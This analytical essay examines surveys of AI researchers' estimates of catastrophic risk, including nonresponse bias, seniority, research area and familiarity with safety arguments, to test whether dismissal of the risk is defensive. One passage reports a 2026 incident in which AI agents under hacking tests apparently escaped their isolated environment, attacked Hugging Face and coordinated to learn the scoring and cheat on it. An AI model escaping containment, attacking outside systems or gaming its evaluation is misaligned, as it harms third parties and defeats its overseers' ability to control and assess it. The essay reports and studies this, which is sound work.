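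Answers about priority also depend on what respondents are asked to prioritize. In 2023 Grace's team presented Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016, and the figure was 72% in 2024. The survey defined safety research broadly, as any work mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, so a researcher could support more of it without having extinction in mind.

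The gap between 10% and 3% should exist whether or not researchers are defensive. Defensiveness could lead someone to accept a 10% chance of losing everything and still worry more about fake videos, much as Bengio for years followed the argument without letting it disturb him. People also worry more about harms they can already see, and some may expect the catastrophe to be far off or think others are better placed to prevent it. The gap would support the defensiveness hypothesis only if it were wider among researchers with more to lose, and neither survey's published results include that comparison.

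Dismissal involves judging that the worry itself is confused, whereas a researcher can give a low probability and still respect people who give a high one. The nearest direct measure of dismissal is a 2023 question, answered by 671 respondents, about how far people's concerns over future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these respondents, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", 55% in total. Another 29% chose "somewhat", and 17% chose one of the two lower options. The 2022 answers were similar, with 59% in the top two categories.

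The question doesn't specify whose concerns it means, so this result may not show the dismissive majority that Russell and Yampolskiy complained about. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public. A researcher whose relatives ask about killer robots could choose "to a large extent" without considering Russell's or Bengio's concerns. "Future risks" could also include unemployment or surveillance.

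The answers also can't all come from people who think the risk is negligible. In the whole sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The 671 were randomly selected from that sample, so roughly 58% of them should have done so too. Among the 671, 55% thought most worry about AI is confused. The two shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% or so must hold both views. The share who dismiss the risk outright is probably closer to the 11% who chose "almost entirely", though even they may have had the public in mind.

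None of these questions records why people answered as they did. The answers can show how common dismissal is and, with enough respondents, whether it is more common among people with more at stake.

### Who does not answer

The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates are ordinary for surveys sent to a long list of busy specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict about 10% for a mailing of this size. A survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large nonresponse bias, which is the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't.

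Simple arithmetic shows how large it could be in principle. The true share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome is a weighted average of two groups:

true share = response rate × share among respondents + (1 − response rate) × share among non-respondents

In the 2023 round, 15% of those invited responded, and 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Those respondents were 5.7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 38%). Nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered. If none of them would have given at least a 10% chance, the true share is 5.7%, and if all of them would have, it is 90.7%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the share lies between those two figures. For the 2024 round, with 10% responding and 51% of them giving at least a 10% chance, the range is 5.1% to 95.1%.

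Both ends of these ranges are implausible. The lower end would be correct only if none of the 15,681 people who had a working address and didn't reply in 2023 would have given 10% or more. That would require researchers to know the survey's topic and decide whether to take part almost entirely based on their opinion about it.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, but it included the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so some recipients could have guessed more. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, which is known for its alarm about AI, and saw no systematic difference in replies. She describes this as an informal test. She was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time.

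People who dislike questions about extinction could also have opened the survey and left. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished. Grace calculates that the medians would still have been 5% even if the 5% who didn't finish had been the least worried people in the sample and another 5% of equally unworried people had skipped the last extinction question.

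The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These differences are large, but they affect the results only to the extent that the missing people hold different views. Respondents from industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, and seniority made little difference. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for others, so hearing from more of them would have raised the overall figures slightly.

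Comparing backgrounds can't rule out a difference in opinion between people with the same background. A worried professor may be more willing than a relaxed one to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, which puts a rough limit on how many committed safety researchers took part. Grace also excluded everyone who had thought about the subject more than a little. The median among the rest, most of whom could barely have had a view before opening the survey, was again 5%. This is her best evidence that campaigners did not create the result, though equally uninformed people who ignored the invitation might still have given lower numbers.

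For a less extreme estimate of the likely error, suppose opinion affected participation as strongly as working in industry did. Researchers who see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then be 61% as common among non-respondents as among respondents, or the reverse. If they were more eager to answer, their share among non-respondents would be 23% and the true share about 25%. If they were less eager, the true share would be about 59%. The published 38% is therefore too uncertain to be treated as correct to within a few points. But even the lower figure would mean that a quarter of published AI researchers see this level of risk, which makes it hard to call the worry a fringe view.

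Self-selected audiences give quite different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes people who answered an adapted version of the general extinction question before a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the event also took place more than two years later, and its questionnaire offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in.

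The University College London survey is more exposed to nonresponse bias than AI Impacts' survey. Grace puts its response rate at 4% and complains that its designers did not explain clearly how they chose whom to invite, seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed answers, and reported no attempt to measure nonresponse bias. She is defending a competing survey, but 4% is a low response rate. The finding that few researchers name extinction first is still believable because AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order, though the exact figure of 3% is less trustworthy.

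Nonresponse mainly threatens the test of defensiveness if its pattern differs between groups. If unworried researchers are equally likely to ignore the invitation wherever they work, academia and industry will both look somewhat more worried than they are, and the comparison between them will still be roughly right. But if unworried academics answer out of courtesy to fellow academics while unworried company researchers delete the email, the industry sample will look too worried in comparison, and a real gap of the kind the hypothesis predicts could disappear. The most defensive researchers might also avoid anything that reminds them of AI risk, though the vague invitation offers some protection against this because it gave them little to avoid.

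### The missing frontier laboratories

The simple defensiveness hypothesis makes its most distinctive prediction about frontier employees, the people these surveys reach least. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks they are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues it uses to build its invitation list. Employees whose work stays secret are never invited, so payments and reminders can't correct the omission. The survey's "industry" group also combines the few frontier employees who do publish with people at every other kind of company.

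Studies that recruit in other ways have had the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Of its 272 participants, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. Nearly all had at least two years of experience working on AI risk, so the panel doesn't represent machine learning researchers in general either.

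### Answers from before the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. By September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger was putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

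Every large survey of researchers is older than these events. AI Impacts collected its latest answers 19 months before the attack, but they appeared in the same month as Coxon's warning, and many readers took them as a response to it. The University College London survey and the Delphi study had also been published by then. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom already named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Old answers are a poor guide to how worried researchers are now, but they are more useful for comparing groups, since everyone in a given round had seen the same public events.

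Newer polls are small. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Even with a perfectly random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For the difference between two equal groups within the sample, say academics and company staff, the margin would be about 20 points, so the poll could miss a very large gap.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, only 34% preferred slower progress, and the same share preferred faster. The two surveys questioned different people and asked different things. AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's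 future, while the new survey asked whether to slow or stop the frontier companies. The incidents of the summer may also have changed people's minds.

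## Whether senior researchers worry less

Senior AI researchers seem to worry about catastrophe roughly as much as junior ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The share was similar among heavily cited researchers, but about 10 points lower among people with 20 or more years in their field. The defensiveness hypothesis predicts such a gap, but that group was probably so small that chance could explain it.

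### The 2023 figures

Grace and colleagues published the share for nine groups.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
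| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

People with at least 100 citations were more concerned than the sample as a whole, so those with fewer than 100 were probably less concerned. That would contradict the hypothesis, which predicts that the least established researchers worry most. Above 100 citations, concern falls slightly as citations increase. Concern is about the same across PhD start years, except in the earliest group. It declines steadily to below the overall figure only when researchers are grouped by years in the field.

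The three groups in that decline are nested, so they are not three separate findings. A researcher with 25 years in the field counts towards all three rows, and a few unworried veterans could lower the share in every one. Nesting also hides how much the separate experience bands differ. As an illustration, if each group contained half the people in the one above it, starting from all respondents, the shares would be 61.2% for people with less than 5 years in the field, 57.4% for 5 to 9 years, 54.8% for 10 to 19 years and 48.0% for 20 or more.

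Whether such a slope means anything depends on how many people are in each group. The table doesn't give the group sizes, but we can roughly estimate their total from other numbers in the paper. The chart of forecasts by citation count covers 229 people, which is about 62% of the 369 respondents whose backgrounds Grace's team looked up. Because 62% of all respondents gave a usable forecast for high-level machine intelligence, this is consistent with the chart drawing on those 369. The chart by time in field covers 208 people, which by the same reasoning suggests a sample of about 340. So the rows on seniority probably describe parts of a group of 340 to 370 people, whereas the figure for all respondents comes from 2,704.

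The rounding of the percentages gives another clue. A share of 48.0% could be 12 people out of 25, 24 out of 50 or 36 out of 75, but no other group smaller than 98 can produce it. The standard error, which measures how far a share typically strays by chance, is:

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ group size)

A share near 57% has a standard error of about 10 points in a group of 25, 7 in a group of 50, and 6 in a group of 60 or 75. The share among researchers with 20 or more years in the field is 9.8 points below the overall figure, which is less than two standard errors if their group was any of these sizes. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the group had a little over 100 people, nearly a third of everyone whose time in the field was apparently known. That is unlikely, since the median respondent had worked in their area for 5 years.

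Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect on answers to this question. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it for the veterans. If there were 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true share would run from about 34% to 62%, which is wide enough to include both a large reduction in concern with long service and a slight increase.

This result gives the defensiveness hypothesis little support. With 24 of 50 veterans worried, even a theory that predicted exactly 48% would gain a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 over the theory that veterans are like everyone else. The actual support is weaker, because no version of the hypothesis made so exact a prediction. Anyone who picks out the 48% after seeing the table should discount it further, because it is the lowest of the nine figures.

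The 5% threshold also makes the groups harder to compare. The median answer was 5%, so a researcher who moves from 5% to 3% changes the published share, while one who moves from 40% to 5% does not. Average probabilities for each group would show whether senior researchers who accept some risk think it is smaller than other researchers do.

Senior researchers did not give noticeably later dates for high-level machine intelligence either. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect, although the groups compared had only 36 to 65 people. So there is little sign that senior researchers reassure themselves with distant forecasts.

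All these answers date from October 2023, and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round does not break the results down by seniority.

### What "senior" can mean

Testing the defensiveness hypothesis requires a measure of how much a researcher would lose by accepting the risk. Years in a field are a fairly good proxy, because they reflect how much past work someone would have to reassess. The decline is steepest on this measure, which slightly supports the hypothesis. But the table counts years in the current field, so a professor who moved from computer vision to language models in 2020 may appear as a newcomer despite decades of earlier work on AI.

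Citations measure reputation, but a high citation count does not necessarily mean a long career to defend, because people in machine learning can become highly cited very young. Aidan Gomez was a student intern at Google when he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers have since cited that paper well over 100,000 times.

The year someone started a PhD reflects both their age and their generation. A researcher who started in 2003 was older in 2023 than most colleagues, and had also trained a decade before *Superintelligence* made the risk argument widely known. If this researcher is less worried, the reason could be a long career to protect or an education that never covered the subject. A single survey can't separate the two, because everyone who started in 2003 was surveyed twenty years after starting. Separating them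 would require surveying the same people over many years, or comparing people who started at different times at the same career stage.

Tenure protects a professor's income but not their self-image, so it should make AI risk easier to accept only if professors dismiss it to protect their income. Grace and colleagues report no results by tenure.

The simple form of the defensive dismissal hypothesis predicts that people who run laboratories worry less than their staff, because they have the most at stake. One report from a frontier laboratory suggests the opposite. The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote in 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

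Marks's remark is one employee's impression of his colleagues, and Anthropic is an unusual company. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, so its most senior people were worried before they had a company to protect. They may also know more about unreleased systems than junior staff do, and critics would add that they gain the most from making those systems sound powerful. Any of these could explain what Marks describes, so his remark counts against only the simplest form of defensiveness, in which people with more at stake in AI worry less about its risks.

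A fair comparison would match researchers on age, job security and knowledge of the risk arguments, then test whether they are less concerned when the arguments imply that their own work is dangerous. No row in the 2023 table makes this comparison. The rows can show whether senior researchers dismiss a danger that younger researchers accept, but they contain little evidence of this.

### The poll of AAAI fellows

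Etzioni's 2016 poll went to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The association elects fellows for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years, so nearly all of them were senior.

Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article's title went further and said the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

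Dafoe and Russell objected that the poll asked only about timing. They also pointed out that an earlier survey, which Bostrom had used in his book, had asked about consequences. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Etzioni's poll is even weaker evidence on whether seniority reduces concern, because he did not ask junior researchers. The 2016 AI Impacts survey allows a rough comparison. Grace and colleagues report that the conference authors who answered it gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, then 45 years away. Most of them would presumably also have told Etzioni that superintelligence was more than 25 years off.

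The 20 fellows who answered "never" are the most likely to have been dismissive. Russell has complained about colleagues who defend AI by insisting that it can't succeed, and some of the 20 may have been doing that. Others may have had a technical or philosophical reason to think that machines can't surpass people in wisdom and social skill, and the poll offered no way to tell the two groups apart.

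The survey that Dafoe and Russell cited did include eminent researchers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what probabilities "the best experts" gave. In 2012 and 2013 they questioned four groups, one of which was the 100 most cited authors in AI. Etzioni had objected that Bostrom's data relied on groups such as a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and the Greek association for AI. This table gives each group's average probability that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad effect, which the question described as an existential catastrophe.

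| Group | Replies | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited authors | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 | 6% |

The most cited authors gave a third of the probability that people at the general intelligence conferences gave. Members of the Greek association, who were not selected for fame, gave a slightly lower figure than the most cited authors. This weakens the argument that eminent researchers dismiss the risk defensively because they have the most to protect. The two groups that worried more had gone to conferences about general AI or its philosophy, so interest in the subject explains the pattern better than eminence does.

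The most cited authors' 8% is also close to the 9% average that 2,704 conference authors gave in 2023, when AI Impacts asked almost the same question with a more demanding definition of the machines. The match may be a coincidence, since only 29 of the most cited authors replied and the surveys were a decade apart. Still, Müller and Bostrom's results give no good reason to think that famous researchers are unusually relaxed about AI risk.

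### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

People arguing about seniority often cite Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Few people have more past work to defend, but the three disagree widely about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun, though such lists mix different definitions of catastrophe.

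Hinton became publicly worried at the end of his career. He left Google in 2023, aged 75, and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. According to International Business Times, he told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

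Hinton condemns part of his own life's work, which is hard to explain under the defensiveness hypothesis. If he was about to retire and no longer needed the salary, that might explain why he spoke out, but by his own account he was already worried when he resigned. He also had a self-image to protect, and at 75, with a Turing Award, he had as much to lose as anyone. His remark about an excuse shows that people can comfort themselves about their part in a danger without denying that it exists.

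Bengio likewise changed his mind when new systems made human-level AI seem much closer. He has since moved his own research towards AI safety, so his career now depends partly on the risk being real. Someone surveying him today might attribute his high estimate of the risk to his job, but he became worried before he moved into safety research. Grace and colleagues also thank him by name for answering the 2023 survey, where his answers had the same weight as any other participant's.

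LeCun did not change his mind, and he fits the hypothesis best. Throughout his years leading AI research at Meta, he dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company benefited from having a famous scientist say so. But he also argues on technical grounds that a system trained mainly to predict text can't learn to understand and plan in the physical world as people do, so he doesn't think the systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio are close to human intelligence. Meta was spending billions on language models, so an employee who only wanted to protect its interests would have been unlikely to take this position.

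LeCun and other critics call the published risk percentages gut feelings, and International Business Times notes that Hinton has said much the same about them, including his own. The two men disagree about what to do when nobody can calculate the risk, and Hinton thinks the uncertainty is a reason for caution.

Three cases would tell us very little about seniority even if they were a random sample. If 57.8% of senior researchers gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, as in the whole 2023 sample, a random group of three would contain exactly two such people 42% of the time. If seniority had a large effect and only 40% of senior researchers gave at least a 5% chance, the same result would occur 29% of the time. The likelihood ratio favours no effect over this large effect by less than 1.5, even though the 2023 table suggests a far smaller effect.

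Hinton and Bengio are not a random sample of senior researchers. They are well known as worriers partly because journalists find it remarkable when inventors turn against their invention. A professor of the same age who read the arguments in 2023 and was unconvinced did not make the news. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all among the most eminent researchers alive, so seniority can't explain why they disagree.

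## Research area and familiarity with the risk arguments

AI safety researchers worry much more about catastrophe than other AI researchers do. Defensiveness, exposure and selection would each produce this gap, so it is weak evidence about motive. A better test would compare people who build increasingly general systems with people in narrower areas, but none of the large surveys reports that comparison. There is more evidence on familiarity. Researchers who have thought more about the risk, or who know more AI safety terms, tend to be somewhat more worried, and defensiveness is only one possible reason.

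### Language researchers

Large language models grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the field on its most controversial questions in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to IFLScience, it surveyed people who had co-authored at least two publications in computational linguistics between 2019 and 2022. About 6,300 people were eligible and 327 took part, a response rate of 5%.

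Only 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. But 73% agreed that automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 57% saw recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. So at least 37% agreed that such a transformation was plausible but did not agree that such a catastrophe was. These respondents were not defending AI by insisting that it will never succeed, as Russell complained that some colleagues do.

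Agreement that a catastrophe is plausible was higher among women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%). This could be because these groups have less invested in the field as it is, which would fit the defensiveness hypothesis. But women also rate many technological risks higher than men do in surveys of the general public, where nobody's research career is at stake. In the AI Impacts survey, however, Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, whether good or bad. Both findings could be true if women are more willing to call a catastrophe plausible but less willing to give it a large probability.

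These demographic differences don't show how concern varies within language research. The survey's overall figure combines researchers whose stakes in 2022 were very different, such as those who trained large language models and those who documented the grammar of rare languages.

AI Impacts surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in the same summer, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. Less worry among language researchers would fit the defensiveness hypothesis, because they worked closest to the most general systems. Their figure was 12 points lower, but the two surveys' questions differed too much to show which group was more worried. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and set no deadline for the outcome. Michael's team asked only about this century and let respondents doubt that such machines would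 ever arrive, which should have lowered agreement. Other differences should have raised it, since a nuclear war is less severe than extinction and a 2% chance may already count as plausible, and nobody knows how these effects balance.

It is also unclear which view of AI risk would have served language researchers' interests in 2022. A large majority of the respondents rejected the idea that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. If they had been wrong, much of their specialised work would have become unnecessary. That gave them a motive to doubt the power of large models, but the defensiveness hypothesis is usually about a different motive, which is that people who build such models want to think they are safe.

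### Conference venues

The AI Impacts survey could show how concern varies across all areas of AI, because respondents reported which area they had worked in longest. Grace and colleagues used these answers to study how fast different areas were progressing. They broke down the results on catastrophe by respondents' employer, region, seniority and prior thought about the subject, but not by area.

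The nearest thing they published is a comparison of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four venues added in 2023. They concluded that the two groups held similar opinions. The figures they give are forecast dates. The groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were about three months apart. Their dates for the automation of every occupation were about six years apart, for an event that the whole sample placed 93 years away. For most individual tasks, the dates differed by less than a year.

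This agreement is mainly about timelines, so it can't show that the groups were equally worried about catastrophe. Venue is also a poor guide to what people work on. The comparison groups ICLR with AAAI and IJCAI, but researchers at ICLR mostly study deep learning, as many at NeurIPS and ICML do, while AAAI and IJCAI also attract people who work on planning, logic and other older branches of AI. Of the 1,895 people in the NeurIPS and ICML group, 529 had also published at one of the added venues that year. Groups this mixed could hide even a large difference in concern between people who build general systems and everyone else.

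### People who work on safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023 when AI Impacts asked them about the next 100 years.

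The difference between the two questions exaggerates the contrast, because the summit question did not mention AI and so also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be so bad. But most of the fivefold difference in medians probably reflects different opinions about AI.

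Selection explains much of that difference, because people rarely choose to lead work on a risk they consider negligible. The organisers acknowledged this. A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had also favoured people close to one cluster of views, then asked attendees to read memos by some of that cluster's central figures before polling them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. The summit drew people from policy and advocacy as well as technical research, so the 25% is not an estimate for safety researchers in machine learning.

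Safety leaders also have a stake, since their funding and status depend on other people taking the risk seriously. One result counts slightly against the idea that they talk up their own subject. The organisers asked whether each kind of work should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. Attendees averaged −0.14 for work on misaligned AI taking over, the danger most closely associated with their field, and +0.78 for work on people using AI to seize power. This is weak evidence, because some attendees may work on the second problem and would benefit if it got more resources.

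Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts included a few safety researchers from machine learning. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample. They also disagreed more strongly that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about (1.86 against 2.98), and agreed more that existing methods can produce it (3.57 against 2.54). Their greater concern therefore came with different technical forecasts, as we would expect if the disagreement were honest.

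Field puts the safety group at 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, but all nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one seventh, so seven people probably gave these answers. Even with seven people, a gap of 1.56 points is too large to be due to chance. However, most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, which also funded the study, so they can't represent the whole area.

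### Who knows the arguments

Field wanted to find out where experts agree, why they assess the risk so differently, and how well they know the ideas behind the worry. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Participants needed either at least a year of machine learning experience after their degree or one peer-reviewed paper. He asked them how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety.

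| Concept | Meaning | Experts who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing which variables depend directly on each other | 41% |
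| The alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

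Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Many of these experts knew little about safety, but many were also unfamiliar with ideas from their own field. Empirical risk minimisation describes what most machine learning systems do during training, yet 43% of the experts knew little or nothing about it under that name, and nobody has a motive to avoid learning about it. Researchers specialise and forget what they don't use, so they can be unfamiliar with safety terms without being defensive.

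Knowing the vocabulary is also different from knowing the argument. In the sample, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so at least 14% accepted something like the idea without knowing its name. Someone who knows a phrase like "coherent extrapolated volition" has probably spent time reading a particular community's writing, so the test partly measures contact with that community.

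Answers to Field's statements fell into two clusters. In one, which he calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, people believe that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, people believe that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and that technical researchers ought to worry about catastrophe. The clusters show which answers tended to go together and don't sort everyone into two camps. Some respondents must have held beliefs from both, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

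Honest disagreement would produce the same clusters. Anyone who thinks people can always switch off a misbehaving AI has a good reason to consider catastrophe unlikely. Many researchers seem to doubt a similar step in the argument. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below even odds, and a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction depends on it.

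One of Field's correlations looks more like wishful thinking. He asked when we should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while people who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Some people may believe the technology is controllable because they want it, which would be motivated reasoning, but others may want it because they think it is controllable. Field recorded both opinions at the same time, so his data can't show which came first. Motivated reasoning could also affect people who oppose the technology, since disliking it could lead them to reject the claim that we can always turn AIs off.

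### How strongly familiarity predicts concern

Familiarity and concern were modestly linked in Field's sample. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two measures share about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared). Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

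A few safety researchers may account for much of that second gap. About 23% of the sample, or 20 to 26 people depending on how many answered, knew scalable oversight at least fairly well. Only 15% of them, three or four people, agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on that statement, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, then 21% to 23% of the others who knew it agreed. The gap then falls from 26 points to 18 or 20, which is not statistically significant in groups this small.

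Safety researchers know the vocabulary of AI safety from their work, so they would create a link between familiarity and concern even if learning the arguments had no effect on anyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His data are consistent with that, but they don't show it for researchers outside safety. He also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could, by the same reasoning, attribute their concern to a gap in knowledge.

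AI Impacts asked a much larger sample how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought about the question "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

These medians may make the difference look bigger than it is, because answers bunch at round numbers. About 47% of all respondents gave at least 10%, so the median among people who had thought a lot could reach 9% even if only a slightly larger share of them gave at least 10%.

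The paper's appendix also contains a percentage that is almost certainly wrong. One table reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought more gave over a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less. If the 71% were right, that group's median would be above 10%, but another table in the appendix puts it at 5%.

The figure also conflicts with the result for the whole sample. Adding 71% of 1,113 to 34% of 621 gives about 1,000 people. About 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, so only about 30 of the remaining 970, or 3%, would have done so, although those 970 had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount.

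Two numbers may be swapped. The same column gives 41% as the share of people with more prior thought who gave an extremely good outcome a probability over 10%. If the 41% belongs to extremely bad outcomes and the 71% to extremely good ones, and "greater than 10%" should have been "at least 10%", the figures would fit all the published medians. The share among the remaining 970 people would be 37%, very close to the 38% for the whole sample. The true gap would be 41% against 34%.

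This correction is a guess that hasn't been checked against the open data, so the argument shouldn't rely on either the 71% or the 41%. The medians of 9% and 5% come from the separate question on extinction and don't depend on the faulty table. Judging by those medians, people who have thought more seem somewhat more worried, but their views don't seem completely different.

### Persuasion, interest or avoidance

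There are three obvious explanations for this association. The arguments may persuade people who come across them. People who are already worried may look for the arguments. Or people with something to lose may avoid them, which is the only explanation of the three that involves defensiveness.

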